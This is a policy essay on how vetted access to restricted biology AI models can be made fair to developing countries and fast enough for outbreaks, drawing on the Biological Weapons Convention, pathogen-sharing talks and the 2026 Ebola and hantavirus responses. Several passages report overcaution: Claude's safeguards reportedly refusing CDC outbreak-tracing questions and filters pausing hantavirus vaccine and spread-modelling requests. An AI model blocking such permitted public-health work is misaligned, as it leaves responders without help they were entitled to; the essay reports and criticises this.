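Poor countries may have the most to lose from a pandemic. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that gaps in healthcare and biosecurity make the Global South, broadly the world's developing countries, particularly vulnerable to natural and man-made outbreaks. These countries also waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines. A country that expects another long wait for vaccines has a strong interest in preventing the next pandemic.

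Some governments of developing countries already treat AI misuse as a serious danger. At talks on sharing pathogens in December 2025, Zimbabwe said on behalf of more than 80 countries, most of them developing, that AI is making DNA easier to design and greatly increases the risk of engineered pathogens if the wrong people use it. *Developing countries call for standard PABS contracts under Pandemic Agreement* (Shashikant and de Vito, 2025) reproduces the statement. It is evidence that poorer countries worry about biosecurity too, although Zimbabwe was not endorsing any company's access rules.

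The possibility of secret weapons programs is a reason to treat some countries differently. A government can take over an honest scientist's work, or employ scientists without telling them its purpose, as the Soviet Union did. An AI developer also cannot rely on a government having signed the treaty against biological weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in December 2026 that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). This argument could justify excluding laboratories in a few countries, but not scientists in countries that nobody suspects.

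Weak laboratory oversight is a more widespread problem. With better AI help, a laboratory may attempt more ambitious experiments, and it could have an accident if it can't contain them. NTI found that only 27% of 141 Global South countries had a national AI strategy, and that none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. However, an AI strategy is poor evidence of how safely a country's laboratories handle viruses, and NTI notes that richer countries have taken only first steps themselves. Most rich countries also lacked national oversight of dual-use research in 2021. The risk of accidents is a good reason to check each laboratory's safety, wherever it is, rather than judge it by its country's wealth.

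### The case for wider access

Many dangerous diseases mainly affect places with little access to restricted models. Uganda told the December 2025 talks that its experience with Ebola, Marburg and mpox had made fair sharing of medical benefits "a matter of life or death". The Africa Group (2025), which negotiates for African countries, describes developing countries as the main source of the pathogen samples and genetic data that a sharing system would cover. This is a negotiating position, not a count of outbreaks, and a pandemic could also begin in a rich country. But drug companies have little to earn from diseases that mostly affect poor people, so local scientists may be the only ones working on them.

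Researchers who study local diseases have knowledge that a distant team would need from them. A group in Boston could design a Lassa vaccine, but it would depend on people in Nigeria for samples and for information about patients and local strains. This is a strong argument for giving laboratories that study local diseases access to these capabilities, but a weaker one for giving access to a biologist in the same country whose work is unrelated to those diseases.

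Nationality is a crude sign of intent. If a country had 20,000 biologists and 50 of them worked on weapons, barring all the country's biologists would exclude 399 uninvolved scientists for each weapons scientist. Barring only named institutes would exclude far fewer uninvolved scientists, though a government could move its program to an unlisted one. Someone who fears a pandemic enough might still accept the broader bar. Even so, a rule that covers all foreigners, as the US export order of June 2026 did, would be hard to defend.

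Few people in this debate want to give everyone access or to exclude whole regions permanently. Balancing security with equitable access is one of the two central principles of NTI's managed-access framework. NTI wants the organisations that host biological tools to judge users by transparent and consistent criteria, and funders to help pay for the infrastructure. It also urges governments in the Global South to press for rules in the countries where developers build the models, while making sure that the rules don't hold back healthcare. These recommendations don't specify how much security a developer should give up for a given gain in access.

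### Articles III and X of the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments have argued about a similar balance since the 1970s. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same virus culture can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

Under Article III, member states may not transfer banned agents or weapons to anyone, or help any state, group of states or international organisation "in any way" to make or acquire them.

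Article X commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, and gives them the right to take part. Members able to do so must also cooperate in applying biology to prevent disease. All members must carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering one another's economic or technological development.

The two articles are compatible on paper, since one concerns weapons and the other peaceful work. They conflict when the same knowledge serves both purposes and the supplier can't be sure what the recipient wants it for. AI developers have the same difficulty with dual-use questions.

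States have tended to emphasise the article that suits them. Members of the Australia Group, mostly wealthy countries that informally coordinate export controls on biological and chemical goods, regard licensing as a way to meet their duty under Article III. Many developing countries, often speaking through the Non-Aligned Movement, have objected that a self-selected group of exporters is denying them what Article X promises. Exporters reply that requiring a licence is different from refusing one. The convention's review conferences have repeatedly called for more scientific exchange and training, and for national laws that respect Article X. They have not settled who decides whether a particular refusal is reasonable.

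A country that is refused access can also do little about it. Guterres noted that the convention has no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. A member can ask others for consultations, or complain to the UN Security Council about a breach, but neither is a practical way to get a scientist's account approved.

The convention binds states, so Anthropic doesn't violate it by turning down a laboratory in Malawi. But the US government is a party, and both articles apply when it influences who may use Mythos. Checking each applicant's purpose fits the two articles fairly well, while a ban on all foreigners is much harder to reconcile with Article X. A government could still argue that "possible" in that article means possible without unacceptable danger.

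### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Another argument for wider access is that countries that supply samples and data should share in what others make from them. Indonesia made this argument most forcefully during the spread of H5N1 avian influenza.

In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) recounts that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that developing countries gave their samples for free and then couldn't afford the resulting products.

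Indonesian officials also accused laboratories of breaking WHO guidance. According to CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008), the WHO said in March 2005 that its reference laboratories should not pass samples on without the supplying country's permission.

Critics called Indonesia's position dangerous, because the WHO needed the samples to track how the virus was changing and to prepare vaccines. Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health* said that since 2005 the country had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people, 110 of whom had died. The US delegation told the WHO's members in May 2007 that every country had a responsibility to share viruses without preconditions.

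International law did not clearly settle the dispute. Fidler found that no treaty in force when it began required Indonesia to share samples. Revised health regulations that took effect in June 2007 required countries to provide "public health information", but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this included a physical virus. Indonesia also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over the genetic resources in their territory. Fidler doubted that a treaty meant to conserve useful species applied to a virus that everyone wanted to eradicate.

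An article in The Jakarta Post (2008) compared the vaccine makers to someone who borrows a bicycle, repaints and slightly modifies it, and tries to sell it back to the owner at a higher price. The comparison fails in one respect that Fidler identified: Indonesia had not created or looked after the virus, which had invaded the country. But people in the affected country do have to find patients, take samples and test them, often on a small public budget. A claim based on that work is stronger than one based on owning the virus.

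Withholding the samples got results that earlier appeals had not. In May 2007 the WHO's members asked for an international vaccine stockpile and for ways to distribute pandemic vaccines fairly, and they later agreed on a framework linking the sharing of influenza viruses to benefits. Shashikant and de Vito say the framework is generally considered an innovative way of promoting equity. But de Lima Campos and Sylvester, two scientists from Brazil and Namibia, say in a sponsored opinion article, *Open access or open extraction?*, that it secured the viruses without reliably delivering benefits to the countries that provided them.

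### Pathogen sharing under the Pandemic Agreement

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly in response to the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. De Lima Campos and Sylvester write that by late 2021 developed countries had given more than one dose per person on average, while developing countries had given fewer than four doses per hundred people. China and India had vaccinated hundreds of millions of people by then, so the second figure can only describe the poorest countries, but the gap between those countries and developed ones was very large.

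Article 12 of the agreement sets up a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and users would share the benefits "on an equal footing". Under the WHO's March *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

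None of this is in force yet. The agreement will not open for signature until countries finish the annex on PABS (Morich, *The Pandemic Agreement on Hold*, 2026), and at least 60 countries must then ratify it. Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026, and the annex is now due at the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After two weeks of talks in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

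Much of the dispute is about vetting, and the usual roles are reversed because the Africa Group wants stricter checks than the European Union (EU) does. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Pandemic Talks* that the Africa Group wants each user of pathogen data to register once and receive a credential. The data would stay with the country or a regional centre, where users would run their analyses, and only the results would leave. The EU prefers to keep a mixture of existing databases, some of which allow anonymous use. The EU and other industrialised countries have warned that heavy contractual requirements could slow research, burden smaller companies and drive users to other sources, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*.

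Researchers make very similar complaints about vetted access to AI, and AI developers justify vetting with some of the same arguments others make for registering data users. In February 2026, scientists and civil-society groups asked the WHO's members to require everyone who uses pathogen data to verify their identity, partly because people can recreate a virus from its published sequence (Down To Earth, *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact*, 2026).

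Supporters of the African proposal can't consistently object to an AI company vetting users, but they can object to the terms. De Lima Campos and Sylvester want every user of the data to go through the same simple registration, with a verified institution, whereas Mythos's only confirmed biology users are in the United States.

### Does access to AI count as a benefit?

The March draft doesn't name AI tools as a benefit. A company that used the shared sequences commercially, but didn't make medical products, would have to contribute money and choose at least one other benefit from a list. The list includes research cooperation and "other forms of technology transfer", so an AI company could probably choose to offer vetted access to a biology model. But a country that had supplied sequences could not insist on access, because the choice would be the company's.

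The draft covers only pathogens that could spread continuously between people and cause a pandemic emergency. People mostly catch Lassa from rodents, so Nigeria might get nothing under the system for its Lassa sequences. Negotiators were still discussing this definition in September (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

It would also be difficult to show which AI companies owed anything. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that a model trained on millions of sequences doesn't keep them as separate records, so nobody can usually prove that one country's sequence led to a particular drug design. Love proposes that governments instead require any manufacturer that wants to sell pandemic products to sign a contract with the WHO, whether or not it used shared data. That would give poorer countries a firmer claim to vaccines,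 but no claim on an AI company that doesn't sell medical products. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is also not joining the agreement.

Even a country with a good claim to benefits might not have a claim to dual-use AI access. A supporter of restriction could say that vaccines are a safer way to meet that claim than a tool for designing viruses. The usual answer is that promises of vaccines failed in the last pandemic, and a country able to design its own vaccines would depend less on them. It would still need factories to make the vaccines, so AI access would be a poor substitute for doses.

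### Equal criteria, equal chances and equal outcomes

People who call for equal access may want the same criteria for every applicant, the same chance of meeting those criteria, or the same results. A developer that treats everyone honestly can still provide one of these without the others.

Two hypothetical countries have equal populations. The richer one has 200 virology laboratories, 180 of them with a biosafety officer. The poorer one has 50, and only 10 have an officer. All the laboratories apply for access, and the developer approves every one whose biosafety officer signs the application.

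| | Richer country (200 laboratories) | Poorer country (50 laboratories) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule for both | 180 approved (90%) | 10 approved (20%) |
| A funder pays for 35 more officers in the poorer country | 180 approved (90%) | 45 approved (90%) |
| The developer drops the requirement in the poorer country only | 180 approved (90%) | 50 approved (100%) |

Laboratories in both countries face the same criteria, but those in the richer country are four and a half times as likely to meet them. Paying for more officers makes the chances equal, but the poorer country still has only a quarter as many approved laboratories for the same number of people. Dropping the requirement in the poorer country barely narrows that gap and removes a safety check. To match the richer country's 180 approved laboratories at the same approval rate, the poorer country would need 150 more laboratories, which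 an access policy cannot create.

Judging all applicants by the same criteria is a reasonable minimum, and developers can do it at little cost. A rule that excludes applicants by nationality doesn't meet even this standard. Giving applicants an equal chance of meeting the criteria costs money, but when that money pays for biosafety officers, it improves both security and fairness.

It would make little sense for an access program to aim for the same number of approved laboratories in every country, because countries differ in how many virologists they have and which diseases they face. Who receives vaccines and treatments matters more. The Africa Group wants the WHO to distribute these according to health risk and need, which could mean giving some countries much more than an equal share.

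### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of the dispute over unequal access is factual, even when people state it in moral terms. They disagree about how much a restricted model would help an attacker, whether a freely available model would help just as much, and how much faster local scientists would work with access.

Small differences in the estimated risk can change whether wider access seems justified. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wider access would save 500 lives a year through better work on local diseases, but would also slightly raise the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. Access looks worthwhile if the added chance is one in 100,000 a year, which means 100 expected deaths a year, but looks like a mistake if it is one in 10,000, which means 1,000. No one can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, so two people who care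 equally about Nigerian patients could reach opposite conclusions.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. One person may think a risk of one in 100,000 is worth taking, while another objects that most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it. They may also disagree about whether an honest scientist should lose access because of what their government does, whether a country that collects samples should get a share of the resulting products, and whether an AI company should pay to remove disadvantages it did not cause.

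## Can vetted access keep up with an outbreak?

An institution that a developer has already approved can use a restricted model on the first day of an outbreak, but one that applies that day has to wait for a review, and the work the model could have helped with may be over before the developer decides. How much the delay matters depends on how long the review takes and whether the delayed work is holding up a vaccine, test or treatment.

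### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international goal to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The G7 countries took it up in 2021, after the first COVID-19 vaccines had taken most of a year to develop. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is one of its main supporters.

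An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda tested the goal in 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the virus behind most Ebola outbreaks. No licensed vaccine or treatment specifically targeted it, according to CEPI's *Bundibugyo R&D funding appeal*. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which tracks progress on the mission, started its 100-day clock on 18 May, after the WHO declared an international emergency. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) put day 100 on 25 August.

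No vaccine had been approved by day 100 of the Bundibugyo emergency, according to CEPI's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, although responders had reached some milestones faster than during COVID-19. CEPI's *100 days into the BDBV response* (2026) concludes that the speed and fairness of a response depend on what is already in place on day 1. CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* lists what that involves: research on high-threat groups of viruses, manufacturing and regulatory plans agreed in advance, and teams ready to respond. Access to AI models could be part of the same preparation.

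### Where could AI save days?

Scientists first characterise the pathogen by sequencing its genome from patient samples and comparing it with known relatives. An AI model can help predict which of the pathogen's proteins the immune system will recognise, whether existing antibodies will still bind to it, and which mutations might let it escape them, but developers restrict some of this help.

Tests come next, and they are usually simpler. A laboratory test for a virus detects a stretch of genetic material that all the circulating strains share and other viruses lack. Software can find suitable stretches quickly, and knowing where they are does little to help an attacker.

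Scientists designing a vaccine choose which part of the virus to show the immune system, as the Nigerian researcher did for Lassa. An antibody or other protein designed to block the virus must bind tightly to it, and Mythos 5.1's designs for these proteins succeed far more often than is usual in the field. Because a laboratory can test dozens of designs at once, the higher success rate would save the most time when an ordinary batch would have produced nothing useful and forced the team to start again.

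Help with lab protocols could also save days, but during an outbreak this often means help with growing or handling the virus, the kind of help developers restrict most tightly.

*OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that CEPI is already using GPT-Rosalind in its 100 Days Mission work, including on Bundibugyo. The report appeared on day 12 of the outbreak clock, too early to show whether the model had saved any time.

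### What a four-week review costs

OpenAI's program documents give no waiting times, so suppose a developer takes four weeks to review an application. An institution that applies on day 1 would have 72 of the 100 days left after the review.

The institution can still work without the model during those 28 days, but it loses the model's help at the start, when most of the design happens. Suppose a vaccine takes 20 days to design without the model, and the model would double the team's speed. With access from the beginning, the team finishes in 10 days. If approval takes three days, 17 days of ordinary work remain, which the team completes in 8.5 days with the model, for a total of 11.5. If approval takes 28 days, the team finishes the design eight days before approval arrives, and the model saves no design time.

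A consortium may have to wait even longer. A hospital might collect the samples, a university design the vaccine, a company make it, and a government laboratory test it on the live virus. If the developer reviewed the four institutions one after another, at four weeks each, the reviews would take 112 days, longer than the whole mission. The institutions would more likely apply together, but a project that needs all four would still have to wait for the slowest review. If each had an independent 80% chance of a decision within four weeks, the chance that all four would have one by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Institutions approved earlier could start work, but they would need to know whether they may share the model's answers with a partner that is still waiting.

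Even an approved institution may need a new approval when an outbreak begins, because its existing one may cover only a particular project. A laboratory approved for work on influenza, for example, may not be approved for work on Ebola.

### Does design set the pace?

This delay matters little if the slow part of making a vaccine comes after the design, and there is good evidence that it usually does. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the sequence for their COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Even if AI had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days out of about 11 months.

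The Bundibugyo response had similar limits. At day 100, CEPI said it needed $128 million in emergency funding to avoid delaying the late-stage trials, and warned that faster design is not enough if manufacturing capacity isn't ready. Surveillance and contact tracing in the affected area were also too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout. Designing a vaccine five days sooner would not have made it available any sooner, because it would still have had to wait for funding or manufacturing.

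CEPI tried to shorten these later stages by running them in parallel. It committed up to $50 million for laboratory testing and first human trials of a Moderna candidate based on the company's existing mRNA technology. CEPI said when it announced the funding that it would also support making doses during the early trials, so that large trials could begin immediately if the first results were good. Overlapping the stages this way could save far more time than designing a candidate faster, and it doesn't require access to a restricted model.

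However, designing a vaccine won't always be as easy as it was for COVID-19. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and already knew which protein to use and how to stabilise it. For a virus from a poorly understood family, choosing the target could take much longer. Design is also a larger share of the work for a diagnostic test than for a vaccine, because a test doesn't need a long trial in thousands of healthy people.

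A model could also save time by helping a team choose a better vaccine candidate, even if the choice itself were no faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a candidate has a 30% chance of failing in a trial and each failure delays the vaccine by 60 days. Lowering that chance to 20% would save six days on average. The team would need access to the model before choosing the candidate, which is another reason to finish vetting early.

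Because trials and manufacturing are slow, dropping checks during an emergency may save little time, so the case for it is weaker. The case for completing checks beforehand is largely unaffected, because doing so doesn't reduce security and could still save days.

### The hantavirus outbreak

Public-health scientists need AI for more than vaccine design. In spring 2026, hantavirus, which people mostly catch from rodents, broke out on a cruise ship. The first two deaths were on 11 and 26 April, according to a letter from Senator Raphael Warnock to the US health secretary (2026). Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reportedly ran into Claude's biology safeguards while responding to the outbreak.

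The most detailed account, Digi.no's Norwegian article *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), reports that Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen" when the CDC wanted to trace the outbreak. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions the episode more briefly. Both articles draw on Wall Street Journal reporting, so they are probably not independent confirmation. Neither gives the wording of the questions, the version of Claude, how long the problem lasted or how the CDC resolved it.

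It is also unclear how CDC staff had access to Claude. By mid-April, their parent department had barred its employees from using the model because of the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. The department may have made an exception or lifted the ban, or the blocked researchers may have had access some other way. If the ban still applied, it restricted government scientists' use of Claude more than the safeguards did.

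Other users had similar trouble that May. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post on the forum Hacker News, pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The safety filter paused the chat and offered an older model. Questions about the virus itself went through, so its name alone did not trigger the filter. Another user reported that Sonnet 4.6 paused a request to model the spread of hantavirus in the United States. These posts from members of the public don't show what happened at the CDC, but they make the reported block more believable. They also show that the filters could interfere with outbreak questions even before Fable 5's much broader restrictions arrived in June.

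If the CDC really was asking how an outbreak had spread around a ship, vetting was the wrong remedy. Tracing cases gives an attacker very little help, so the classifier should allow it for everyone. Approving the CDC would have helped its own staff, but a hospital treating a passenger, or a port health office in another country, would still have been blocked. Anthropic's August update exempted many elementary questions, but it isn't clear how much professional outbreak work the exemption covers.

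A four-week review for restricted work on a vaccine or treatment would have taken up much of the response. A laboratory that applied on the day of the second death would have received its decision on 24 May. CDC (2026) ended its response on 24 June, one month later.

### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a program for defensive work, in late May, less than two weeks into the Bundibugyo emergency. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the program's purpose as helping trusted developers build practical tools before the next biological threat emerges. OpenAI pays for the developers' access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch what they build.

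Applicants can model how a disease spreads, watch for new outbreaks, develop treatments and vaccines, or work on non-pharmaceutical interventions such as ventilation and masks, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. OpenAI's later action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, explicitly counts natural outbreaks as biological threats, so applicants don't have to be working on defences against deliberate attacks.

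The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated, and small and medium-sized teams can apply if their project has a clear public benefit. The first partners include CEPI, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Two more, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using the model to screen DNA orders.

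Governments have a separate route. Buntz reports that OpenAI offered access to selected US agencies and allied partners for work such as early-warning systems and outbreak planning. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*, the developer program is open to qualified applicants worldwide, and government access is expected to expand. A university in Kampala could therefore apply in May with a plan for a diagnostic tool, but it is much less clear whether Uganda's health ministry could get access as a government partner.

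The developer program mattered because OpenAI did not open ordinary access to GPT-Rosalind outside the United States until 17 days after day 100 of the Bundibugyo clock. Before then, scientists in the two affected countries would have needed a place in the biodefense program or a partner that already had access.

Free use removes the price barrier, but teams still have to show that they are qualified. A program for developers with a planned application also suits preparation better than emergencies. A hospital laboratory that needs help with a failing test the same day isn't building a product, and it may not have time to describe its plans.

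### CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine

CEPI is developing an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine for Disease X. "Disease X" is a placeholder for a threat nobody has identified yet. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* (Carter and Olsen) describes planned functions ranging from tracking pathogens to designing vaccines and preparing applications to regulators. AI agents would carry out multi-step tasks. Technical development is just beginning, so the platform was not available for either of the 2026 outbreaks.

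Riskier tools and data would require stricter verification, as in the NTI framework, which Carter also co-wrote. CEPI plans to use the same tiers to protect patient records, companies' designs and data that countries share under international agreements. Users who need access to all the tools and data would sign legal agreements with CEPI and its partners. A single agreement covering safety, privacy and ownership would probably save time if it were ready before an outbreak.

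CEPI wants responsible users anywhere in the world to get the data and tools they need. Its intended users include public-health officials and vaccine manufacturers as well as researchers, so the plan covers some groups that Anthropic's free seats exclude. But CEPI has not yet settled the criteria, so a vaccine maker in Senegal can't tell whether it would qualify.

CEPI and the WHO's Africa office discussed the problem at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted a transparent, representative body to oversee decisions about trusted users, and wanted those decisions to take account of local context. Carter and Olsen also call for clear, objective criteria set in advance. These aims conflict because judging local context takes longer than applying a fixed list. CEPI could reconcile them by having African reviewers assess institutions between outbreaks, so that an emergency decision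 would only require checking that the earlier assessment still holds.

### Four ways to speed up access

Developers could shorten the wait in at least four ways. The table compares them with a normal 28-day review. The shorter times and the expiry periods are illustrative.

| Design | Time saved | New opening for misuse | Rule for ending access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 28 days for institutions already approved | More accounts that someone could steal or misuse between outbreaks | Approval expires after a year unless the developer checks the institution again |
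| Fast emergency route | 25 days, if reviewers decide in three | An attacker poses as a responder while reviewers are in a hurry | Access stops after 30 days unless the institution passes a full review |
| Temporary relaxation for one pathogen | 28 days for everyone | Attackers get the same answers as responders | Restrictions return on a set date unless the outbreak continues |
| Requests through a vetted public-health body | Up to 28 days, less any queue at that body | An outsider deceives the body, or its staff pass on dangerous answers | Outsiders lose access when the body closes its outbreak response |

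#### Approval in advance

This is the safest way to gain time, since reviewers can do all the normal checks without hurrying. To limit the extra risk between outbreaks, a developer could keep the permission switched off until a health authority reports an outbreak. An attacker who stole a login before then would get only the ordinary model. The developer and institution would need to practise switching it on, because an expired password or a departed administrator could delay access in the first days of an outbreak.

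Knowing whom to approve is difficult. Large American and European institutions are the easiest to check, but the next outbreak may begin elsewhere. A developer could start with laboratories that already diagnose dangerous viruses in places with repeated outbreaks, and help them with the paperwork. Most of the approvals might never be used in an emergency, but the wasted reviewers' time would be modest compared with a four-week delay in the one place that needed the model.

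#### A fast emergency route

Some useful laboratories will always be missing from the list. For these, a reviewer could confirm the applicant's identity, call the health ministry or a known colleague, and grant access to a hosted model under close monitoring. The full review could continue while the laboratory works. Negotiations over the indemnity are worth postponing, since they do little to show whether an applicant is dangerous.

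An outbreak also gives an attacker an unusually convincing reason to ask about a virus, so reviewers should contact the ministry or colleague using details they found themselves, not a number on the application. They should also limit the first approval to one pathogen and the stated work.

A developer also needs enough staff to check applications. If 300 laboratories applied in the first week and each check took half an hour, the checks would take 150 hours, or about a week's work for four people. A developer can manage that only if it recruits those people before the outbreak.

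#### Relaxing the rules for one pathogen

Under this design, the developer would loosen its safeguards for the outbreak virus without checking who the user is, much like the outbreak exception in the BDL proposal. Of the four designs, only this one would help a rural hospital that has no time to apply for access.

It is also the riskiest, because a method for growing one Ebola virus may work for its relatives, and nobody can take back the model's answers once the restrictions return. The virus may also be easier to obtain during an outbreak, because more clinics and laboratories are handling samples.

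A narrower outbreak exemption would be much easier to defend. The developer could let everyone ask about tracing cases, treating patients and designing tests, while keeping help with growing or altering the virus for vetted users. It would still block requests for help making the virus spread more easily. This requires a classifier that can tell these requests apart, and current ones make many mistakes. Anthropic took about two months to improve its rules after Fable 5's launch, so developers should write and test exemptions for the main virus families before an outbreak.

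Many of these questions are harmless even when there is no outbreak. A developer that finds it can safely answer them during an emergency should consider continuing to answer them afterward.

#### Going through a public-health body

A developer could instead approve one body, such as a national public-health institute or Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency. Local laboratories would send it their questions, and its scientists would submit them to the model and check the answers before passing them on. These scientists may know the laboratories' staff and notice a request that makes no sense for the outbreak.

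But the body could quickly become the slowest part of the system. If 50 laboratories each sent four questions a day and the body's staff could answer 40 a day, one day's questions would take five days to clear. Troubleshooting an experiment usually takes several exchanges, so each laboratory would have to queue repeatedly. The body would do better to vouch for laboratories and let them use the model directly, with the developer monitoring their accounts.

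Relying on a single body is also dangerous when politics interferes. The WHO normally coordinates information during an international outbreak, but the United States had completed its withdrawal before the hantavirus outbreak, as KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* describes. The CDC had lost staff and money and had no confirmed leader. Warnock was also alarmed by reports that political appointees were restricting what CDC experts could say. A laboratory that could get access to a model only through the CDC would have depended on an agency whose department had barred Claude. At least two bodies should be able to vouch for any laboratory, preferably ones that do not answer to the same government.

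The best choice depends on the work. A permanent exemption for harmless questions would have been enough for tracing the hantavirus outbreak. Scientists designing a Bundibugyo vaccine needed approval before May, and a fast approval route would have helped any laboratory the developer had overlooked. In either case, it would be hard to justify giving the public restricted help with growing or altering a virus, especially when the vaccine might still have to wait for a factory or a trial.

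## Who should issue credentials, and who should check the issuer?

As of December 2026, each developer decides who may use its restricted models, and the US government has some say in who gets Mythos. If scientists carried a credential, a proof of vetting that any developer could check, an organization other than the developer could do the vetting. The issuer might be a government, an independent body serving several developers, or a regional or international institution such as Africa CDC. The issuer will learn what scientists are planning and will be able to shut them out, so it needs checking too.

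### Developers as issuers

A developer knows its own model better than any outsider. It can match an approval to particular classifier settings, watch how the approved user behaves, and tighten its criteria within a day of discovering an attack. But it is less able to judge an unfamiliar laboratory in a country where it has no staff.

Developers are also inconsistent with one another, and one company's approval may not cover everything a customer does with that company. According to a September approval email from Anthropic's cybersecurity program, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the decision covered a single Anthropic account organisation. A team that uses several must apply for each. Narrow approvals limit the damage if someone steals an account, but they add paperwork.

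A developer has a financial reason to be lenient with large organisations, because the organisations it approves are paying customers. Some applicants may also be its competitors, which would give it a reason to refuse them.

### A reviewer with its own laboratory

Anthropic now does its own biology research. In June 2026 it began working on drugs for diseases that the pharmaceutical industry isn't prioritising, according to *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026). In September its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company had built a wet lab, for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Robots controlled by Claude will do some of the work there.

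Anthropic said that the laboratory was "not for drug discovery specifically" and that it was not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". However, *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (October 2026) describes Anthropic's own drug programs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and research partnerships with six organisations, among them Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines. Deutscher thinks Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines. Even so, a startup working on the same muscular dystrophy would be competing with Anthropic to make a discovery, and a rival of one of the six partners might worry about whom its application would help.

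An application for high-risk use must describe a specific project, and the applicant's later requests to the model can reveal much more. According to Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had zero data retention can keep it until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards become available. The page lists no such exception for life-science customers, so a company with its own drug program may store another drug company's questions for 30 days.

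A dispute between Anthropic and researchers in Copenhagen shows how hard it is to settle suspicions of this kind. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

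Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If that is true, the overlap could be a coincidence, since two groups searching similar databases for similar patterns may well find the same thing. The Copenhagen team cannot verify the company's statement, but an outside auditor could do so by examining the records of who opened the team's conversations and what instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents.

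Anthropic's assurance also concerns transcripts, but a verification program collects project descriptions too. The company could promise the same separation for project descriptions, keep its drug researchers out of application reviews, and let auditors inspect the access records. OpenAI should do the same, because it sells GPT-Rosalind to drug companies and also has a commercial interest in whom it approves.

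### What the US government does for Mythos

The US government first intervened in Mythos access by prohibiting it. After the June export-control order led Anthropic to shut the model down, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in writing that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and institutions were to get it, but Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, wrote that it was unclear which ones. The release was aimed at cybersecurity firms, so it is a poor guide to how officials treat biologists.

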